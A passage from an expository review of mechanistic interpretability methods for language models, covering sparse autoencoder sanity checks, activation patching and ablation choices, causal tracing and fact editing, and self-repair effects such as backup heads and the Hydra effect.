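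Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the scores had missed. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many different words while still matching their descriptions. Features in randomised models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, and not that they learn nothing from them.

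In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew, which weakens the defence of sparse autoencoders. According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. (The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that seemed to find activity in a dead salmon.) On that view, the features may still be meaningful, but the score is a poor guide to them.

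In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed the control by keeping the trained language model and randomising part of the autoencoder. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

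They then trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, called "soft-frozen", the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. It also matched the ordinary one on a causal editing test of whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

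However, the soft-frozen version is a poor approximation of random directions. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction, while two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. At most of the sparsity settings tested, completely fixed directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary autoencoder. Training the directions does help, but an autoencoder can achieve most of the ordinary autoencoder's editing score without it.

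The editing result is surprising because editing is an intervention, and editing random directions should not be a good way to change particular facts. This may be partly because the test searches for features that work. For each attribute, it trains a mask that selects which of 73,728 features to transfer from one city to another. With so many to choose from, the selected set can work even if no single feature represents a country.

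### Masks that find a task in random weights

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed how far such a search can go. They gave an image classifier random weights and never changed them. Their procedure learned only which weights to keep:

1. Give each weight a score, separate from its value.
2. Run the network on some images using only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, a fixed share of the total, with the others set to zero.
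3. Adjust the scores in the direction that should reduce the classification error.
4. Repeat with new images.

A search within a large untrained network found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a smaller standard network with trained weights. The subnetwork looks like a circuit by the test of sufficiency, since it performs the task with everything else removed. But the full random network could not do the task, so the search created the behaviour instead of finding the part of the network responsible for it.

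This is possible because the number of subsets grows rapidly with the number of weights. Ten random weights have 1,024 subsets, and some subset will probably have a sum close to any moderate target value. Similarly, a search over millions of weights can find the connections a task needs. Malach and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network. Skills can also be added to random weights without masks. Heap and colleagues cite Zhong and Andreas (2024), who trained only the embeddings of otherwise random transformers and obtained surprising algorithmic abilities.

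Researchers also sometimes look for circuits in language models by training masks over heads or weights. If they train the mask to perform the task, a good result may reflect the search as much as the model. One control is to run the same search, with the same number of adjustable choices, on a random network. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) did this in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, which uses masks to test for linguistic properties. Their masks were more accurate than an MLP probe on pretrained models and less accurate on random ones. A mask can therefore be evidence of what a model has learned, provided the search fails when there is nothing to find. Training the mask to match the model's own outputs, including its mistakes, also makes the search less likely to produce a solution the model had not learned, but does not rule this out.

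### Knowledge neurons

The search for "knowledge neurons" began with a behaviour that the model really had. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT sentences with a missing word, such as one asking for the capital of Ireland, and looked for the MLP neurons responsible for the right answer. They scored each neuron by raising its activation gradually from zero to its normal value ā and adding up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

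score = ā ∫₀¹ ∂P(αā)/∂a dα

Keeping only the neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by about 31%. This causal evidence seemed to show that a fact is stored in a handful of neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the same procedure on grammar, such as whether a noun should be singular after "this" or plural after "these". The procedure located grammatical agreement, which is not a fact about the world, in a few neurons, just as it had located facts. Changing those neurons shifted the probabilities of the two forms, but often not enough to change which one the model predicted.

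Niu and colleagues also tested whether edits to a stored fact carried over to related outputs. If a model has been edited to give a country a new capital, it should be able to name the country when given that capital, and it should apply the new fact to synonyms. Edits based on knowledge neurons did poorly on both tests, as did a well-known editing method that changes MLP weights directly. The researchers concluded that MLP weights hold patterns that help produce certain words, but that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

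The original finding that the neurons affect the answer survives this criticism, but the label is undermined because "stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland" predicts much more than "raises the probability of *Dublin* in sentences like these". In *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) defend a weaker version of the thesis. They found that for many facts, different phrasings pick out different neurons. They suggest that neurons are associated with particular queries and that attention helps select among the neurons.

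### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A structure can be correctly located but wrongly explained. When a language model completes "226 − 68 =", a natural guess is that it uses a circuit for the method taught in school, with one part for each digit and another for borrowing. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and several other models do such arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. By patching activations between prompts, they found a compact circuit in which a few attention heads bring the numbers to the last position, and MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer there.

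In those MLPs, Nikankin and colleagues found what they call a bag of heuristics rather than a sequence of steps. A small share of the neurons did most of the computation, and most of these seemed to follow a narrow rule. One neuron might respond when the answer is between 150 and 180 and raise the scores of numbers in that range, while another might respond when the answer ends in 8. Many numbers satisfy each rule, but 158 satisfies both, so both neurons raise its score.

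They checked the labels by removing the neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of other neurons, chosen at random. This control serves the same purpose as the random groups in Hod and colleagues' experiments.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in some of the same models. They argue that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, with turns that repeat at intervals such as 10 or 100, and add them by combining rotations. The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to one part of a rotation would activate at regular intervals, so on its own it could appear to implement a rule about last digits. Removing neurons one group at a time shows that they contribute to the answer, but not whether they implement separate rules or parts of a single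 method.

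## Intervening on one component at a time

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes the information a component carries. For one attention head and the IOI task, it takes three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt and record the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one.
2. Run the same prompt again, overwrite the head's output with a replacement value such as zero, and let every later layer respond.
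3. Subtract the second logit difference from the first, and average the result over many prompts.

A large drop in performance after ablating a head shows that the head's output mattered, but not what it mattered for. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and ablation can hurt performance by removing any of this information. Patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. Patching in a value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching in a value from an Italian translation changes the language but keeps the landmark.

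### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

A patching experiment compares three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate with another landmark:

1. Clean run: give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations.
2. Corrupted run: give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the output.
3. Patched run: give it "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

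The effect is the share of the lost score that the patch restores:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this component restores half of the logit difference that the corruption removed. Effects can fall below 0 or exceed 1, and the effects of separate components need not add up to 1, because components influence each other.

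The same runs can give quite a different effect on another score. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, "Paris" would have a probability of 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 73% in the patched run, which gives an effect of 0.71. Scoring only whether "Paris" was more likely than "Rome" would give an effect of 1.

Measuring effects by the probability of the right answer can also miss components that work against that answer. Zhang and Nanda found that it missed one of two such heads in GPT-2 small. The right name had a probability of only 0.03 in their corrupted runs, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They recommend the logit difference instead, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can give false positives. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so a patch that only damages the model can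 improve the score. In the example above, damage that made the two cities' logits equal would give an effect of 0.33 without restoring any information about Paris.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components researchers find. In the IOI circuit, three "name mover" heads copy a name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they corrupted only the second mention of the subject, but found all three with almost every variant of the method when they corrupted the two names in the opening clause.

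### What to put in place of an activation

An unnatural replacement value can disrupt a network's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the information removed. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, and the next layer has learned to subtract 5 from what it receives. The component carries no information about the prompt. But if an experimenter sets its output to zero, the next layer computes −5, a value it never had in training, and the behaviour may break down. The component then looks necessary for the task, even though replacing its output with its average, which is also 5, would change nothing.

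| Replacement value | What it deletes | What it leaves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component adds | Nothing | Later layers may never have received a zero there |
| Mean over a set of prompts | Whatever varies across the set | Whatever the prompts share | The mean may be unlike any real activation |
| Resampled from a random prompt | The link to the current prompt | A realistic activation | It brings in facts about the other prompt |
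| Taken from a matched prompt | The difference between the two prompts | Everything they share | Components that handle shared information look irrelevant |
| Original plus Gaussian noise | An amount that depends on the noise level | The remainder | Weak noise deletes too little, and strong noise is unnatural |

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or puts later layers into states that never occurred in training.

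Ablation can do damage by spoofing, which means giving later components misleading information about the prompt. To estimate how much this matters, "Optimal ablation for interpretability" replaces a component's output with the constant that least harms performance on the task. Any constant, including zero or the mean, removes all of the component's information about the prompt, as does a randomly resampled value. If one of these replacements does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this argument, spoofing caused nearly nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation.

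Resampling did worse than the mean even though it inserts a real activation, probably because that activation may carry the wrong names. Values from matched prompts, which use the same sentence with different names, came much closer to the best constant. Zero ablation also ranked the components differently, with a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.907 for the best constant. So the choice of replacement value can change which components look important, as well as how large their effects are.

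Replacing a head's output with the best constant, like replacing it with an average over IOI prompts, can preserve a signal that the head sends on every prompt, so the head will seem unimportant. Zero ablation would reveal the head's importance, but it would also make more unimportant components seem important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits needed more components to perform well when the rest of the model was replaced with zeros rather than averages.

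Researchers usually corrupt a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping one name for another. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they behaved as they would on an ordinary prompt with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name recovered the full logit difference after a swap (an effect of 1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise also made a head that helps with the task appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda consider these results tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study as well as removing information.

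### Two directions of patching

The three runs above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Denoising tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer. Putting a corrupted value into a clean run, which they call noising, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the answer. The two tests can give different results, as they do for the AND and OR gates described earlier.

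Another of their examples is a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. The table shows this circuit alongside the two gates.

| Arrangement | Component patched | Corrupted value into clean run | Clean value into corrupted run |
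|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | A | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| A OR B | A | No effect | Restores the answer |
| "Nobel Peace" chain | Head | Breaks the answer | No effect |
| "Nobel Peace" chain | Neuron | Breaks the answer | Restores the answer |

In the chain, restoring the head does nothing because the neuron still receives a random word where "Peace" should be. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activation already reflects both clean words and the clean head. So an experimenter who used only denoising would find the neuron and miss the head, even though the neuron needs the head to reach that activation.

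A component that restores the answer when patched may still depend on other parts of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". A patch that changes the answer from "America" to "Germany" relies on all the processing the prompts have in common, including whatever makes the model answer with a country, so the patched component is sufficient only when that processing is already happening.

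Noising can miss components in an OR gate. In trained models, OR gates often take the form of compensation, where other components make up for a removed one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this kind of overdetermination can make counterfactual tests in general miss causes. Combining noising with denoising helps, but both can still miss the same component. For example, if the output requires (A OR B) AND D, corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B is still there, and restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because D is still missing.

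### Path patching

Replacing a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. If the answer changes, the experimenter still doesn't know which route the effect took. Path patching tests one route at a time. To measure the effect of head h on a later component r, Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt, and save the activations from both.
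2. Run the original prompt again with h set to its value from the second prompt and every other head held at its original value. Save the activation that r would have had in this run.
3. Run the original prompt once more with r set to the saved activation, let everything after r respond, and measure the logit difference.

Since the other heads stay fixed in step 2, the change cannot reach r through any of them. It can still pass through MLPs, which are recomputed, so a "direct" effect here means one that bypasses other attention heads. If r is the final state of the residual stream, the procedure measures the head's direct effect on the logits.

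Suppose replacing component A lowers the logit difference by 3 in each of two networks. In the first, A affects the logit difference only through a second component, B. In the second, A contributes 2 directly and 1 through B. Replacing A only along the direct route leaves the logit difference unchanged in the first network and lowers it by 2 in the second.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method into a general formalism for stating where a behaviour is located. But testing each edge in a chain separately does not establish that the chain is a circuit. Mueller points out that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. For example, A might raise B from 0 to 1, while the output responds to B only when B is above 2. Then A affects B, and B can affect the output, but A has no effect on the output.

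### Attribution patching

Patching components one by one takes many runs, and a network has far more edges than components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

Here a is the component's activation, a′ is the value that a patch would insert, and ∇M(a) is the rate at which the score M changes with each number in a. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored every edge using only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. On average across their tasks, removing the lowest-scoring edges recovered circuits better than existing automated methods that used real patching.

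Estimating an effect from the gradient is not an intervention, since no activation changes. The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation moves from a to a′. Suppose the score stays at 0 until the activation reaches 1, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Moving the activation from 0 to 3 raises the score by 2, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

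*AtP* (2024) identifies two common causes of such misses. One is saturated attention. When a head already gives almost all its weight to one word, a small change makes little difference even if a large one would matter. The other is a component whose large positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The paper proposes patching random subsets of the components with low estimated effects to put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effects.

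Gradient estimates of patching effects can have large errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared these estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. In GPT-2 small on IOI, a head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by patching but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Selecting the top 20 heads by gradient would have missed this head, though it would have included the other 19 of the true top 20.

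Zhang and Wang's correction adds a term for how the gradient itself changes:

corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a

H holds the second derivatives of the score. The correction moved the missed head up to 12th. Across all the heads in that experiment, it cut the average error for the top five from 18% to 12%, and to 3% when Zhang and Wang split the change into five smaller steps. On IOI in another model, Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down only to 18%. In Pythia-410M, their warning score for unreliable estimates flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. A gradient ranking can therefore give a shortlist, but real patching has to confirm the candidates and test a sample of the components left out.

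### Causal tracing of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. They then restored the clean activations for one word at one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They called this denoising experiment causal tracing.

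Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored an early state while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer had an effect, which suggests that their effect depends on the MLPs in the middle layers.

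"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that the middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies these properties to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

An editing method called ROME was developed to test this. It treats one of the MLP's weight matrices, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The method finds the key k that stands for "Space Needle" and a value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then makes a small change to W so that Wk = v while other keys return nearly the same values. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so success on the edited prompt alone is little evidence for the proposed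 mechanism.

### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, that layer would seem the natural place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea on individual facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For 652 facts the model knew, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

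At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

ROME's edits averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks and editing methods with more varied results, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt like those in causal tracing. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. ROME's uniformly high scores therefore can't explain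 the whole result.

The finding undermines the use of causal tracing to choose a layer for editing. It also weakens a common check on claims about location, in which researchers edit the place they identified and treat success as confirmation. If the same edit would have worked in most other layers, its success does not support their choice. A better check would compare the edit with equally strong edits elsewhere.

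Hase and colleagues' finding doesn't refute the patching results, since restoring middle-layer activations at the subject still brings back the right answer in a corrupted run. They conclude that tracing and editing address different questions, namely which activations carry the fact during a run and where a change to the weights can alter the output. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, a strong edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. This partly fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, although edits also worked well outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and a different way of locating facts, but they tested only short English prompts and no model above 6 billion parameters.

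Later work has questioned how precisely causal tracing locates facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated it in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts and found that the middle-layer peak was two to five times higher when they corrupted the subject with noise than when they swapped it for another subject. Part of the peak also came from restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once. With noise, restoring a window of five layers gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring those layers separately, so the peak describes the window rather than a single layer. The layers may work together, or a wide window may block corrupted information that would otherwise flow back in.

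Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits carry over poorly to related statements, and that many facts don't show the contrast between MLPs and attention that Meng and colleagues had reported. Li and Janson repeated the tracing with a learned constant in place of the noise, and the effect of restoring attention became concentrated in fewer layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% under noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Better tracing of this kind might still fail to predict which layer is best to edit, because ROME worked at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried.

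## Redundancy and compensation: why removing a component can show too little

Removing h1 or h2 alone left the toy network's output unchanged, because each could perform the other's function. Researchers have found less clear-cut cases of this in trained language models, and in 2026 they were still debating what happens in them.

### Two ways for a cause to have a substitute

Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined, like the toy network's output. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's hits nothing. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it would have broken without her throw.

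Under overdetermination, both components send their signal during an ordinary run, but the second adds little because, for example, the neuron receiving both signals is already near its maximum. Under preemption, the first component suppresses the second, and ablating the first removes that suppression. Preemption is easier to find because a researcher can ablate the components already known to matter and look for others that become important. With overdetermination, neither component stands out on its own, so the researcher doesn't know which to ablate first.

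Mueller also warns that the missed components may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will consistently miss more of the components that carry them. But he acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he classes the known examples as preemption. Contributions in these models usually add up, so removing one of several still lowers the score measurably.

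### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first of these examples came from the IOI circuit, where Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once to check that they had not missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching in the model without those heads, found heads that now wrote the name directly to the output, and called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers.

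In the intact model, these eight heads behaved differently from one another. Four closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation, since randomly disabling parts of a network during training favors a network that can work without them.

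### The Hydra effect

That guess failed as a general explanation when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a language model trained without dropout. The model was a version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, and the prompts were 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

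- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is the change in that logit when an experimenter replaces the layer's output with one from another prompt and lets the later layers respond.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should usually be larger because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. To see why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

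They also found a second kind of response. Late MLPs often lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted the answer was gone. McGrath and colleagues call this erasure, and compare it with replacement in a small model. Let a component output x, which equals u in an ordinary run, and let the final output be

y = x + f

Suppose the output is y = x + f, where x equals a signal u when intact and 0 when ablated, and f is a later component's response to x. With complete erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whether or not x is present. With replacement, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is u in both cases. Ablating x changes y in neither network, but in the first the signal didn't reach the output even when x was intact.

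At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later layers' response explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs erasing less, so the image of new heads growing fits the earlier layers better than layer 23.

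### Layer normalisation and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They defined

compensation = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. One study found compensation for many heads in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and, for the same head, varied widely from token to token. On some tokens, ablation improved the prediction.

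Part of the effect needs no response from any head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalisation. A head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes it longer. Removing the head shortens the stream, S falls to a smaller value S′, and the division now amplifies everything that remains:

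change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, on 99% when it was replaced with an average, and on all of them when it was replaced with zero. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda had to cap extreme values to get this figure, and they treat it as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

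Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the compensation to individual neurons that perform erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP often made up for a tenth or more of the direct effect of the head they studied. Different neurons helped on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that compensation was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

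More speculatively, they also suggested that some heads respond to a signal that a task still needs doing, and that whichever head does the task first cancels the signal. As evidence, they found that the backup name movers started copying names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads that attend to the previous word did not seem to have substitutes, so the idea can't cover every head.

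### Looking for components that become important

A more systematic search starts from the components that a researcher already knows about. In July 2026, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed the following test for a candidate u and a known "primary" set S:

1. Ablate u in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate S and record the new output.
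3. Ablate u as well and measure how much the output changes from step 2.
4. Score u by the second change minus the first.

An unused component scores about zero because ablating it does nothing with or without S. A component that always contributes independently also scores about zero, since its effect is the same both times. A high score means u became more important because S was removed. The size of a change depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the method doesn't require a known right answer.

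Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as S and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Their method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best existing method that used only the intact model and 76.7% for the best that used only the damaged model. This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their influence after the same ablation. Two further experiments are more informative.

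In the first, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other sets of three heads instead of the name movers. They chose sets at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The score then ranked the backups above other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to damage in general.

The second experiment tested whether the high-scoring heads compensate for the ablated name movers. Ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Gong and colleagues then repeated the ablation while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented these heads from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing Wang and colleagues' eight backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average,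 though this varied widely between runs. The method therefore found heads that do compensate, although not all of them were among those Wang and colleagues had listed.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score and the freezing experiment ranked components in broadly the same direction 11 times, but rank agreement averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

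### Whether anything switches on

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that downstream components already respond to the signal in every ordinary run, and that an ablation only exposes this response.

An ablation compares two states, present and absent, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried a little over half of the preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on a statement and a′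 on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = m + λ(a − a′)/2

where m is the midpoint between a and a′. The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its ordinary value, at 0 it carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has the partner's value. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, these three values are 6, 4 and 2. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as the partner's value. So zero ablation can overshoot the midpoint, by an amount that differs between prompts.

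At each dose, they measured how much a downstream component contributed to the right verdict. They did this by giving the component the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core under the matching intervention, and seeing how far the preference for the right verdict fell. They propose that this contribution E follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a relay if its γ is positive, meaning it passes the signal on, and a counterweight if its γ is negative, meaning it works against the signal.

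Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In an ordinary run the component contributes −2, so it opposes the right answer. With the signal removed it contributes +1. A researcher who saw only these two values could mistake this linear change for a backup switching on. Testing at λ = ½ could distinguish the two, because the line gives −0.5 there, whereas a switch might still give −2.

Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 downstream directions, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at ½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

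The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, the range of natural activations. Below −1 the response levels off. This weakens the line as an explanation of earlier ablation studies, since by the same account zero ablation often lands outside that range. The explanation is more secure for ablation with an average, which usually lands near the middle. The test at half doses shows only that the response is smooth and close to a line, so some other gentle curve might fit as well. In Mistral, the line failed at the new doses unless own could differ between true and false statements.

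Rushing and Nanda's observation that compensation is noisy is still hard to reconcile with a single law. Ahmad and colleagues reply that ordinary ablations give each prompt a different dose, which would produce some of that noise. But their fits use averages over several hundred pairs of statements, so they don't show that the relationship is linear for individual prompts. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. The interventions differ, though, and swapping one neuron's value for another natural one probably changes the residual stream's length less than removing a whole head does.

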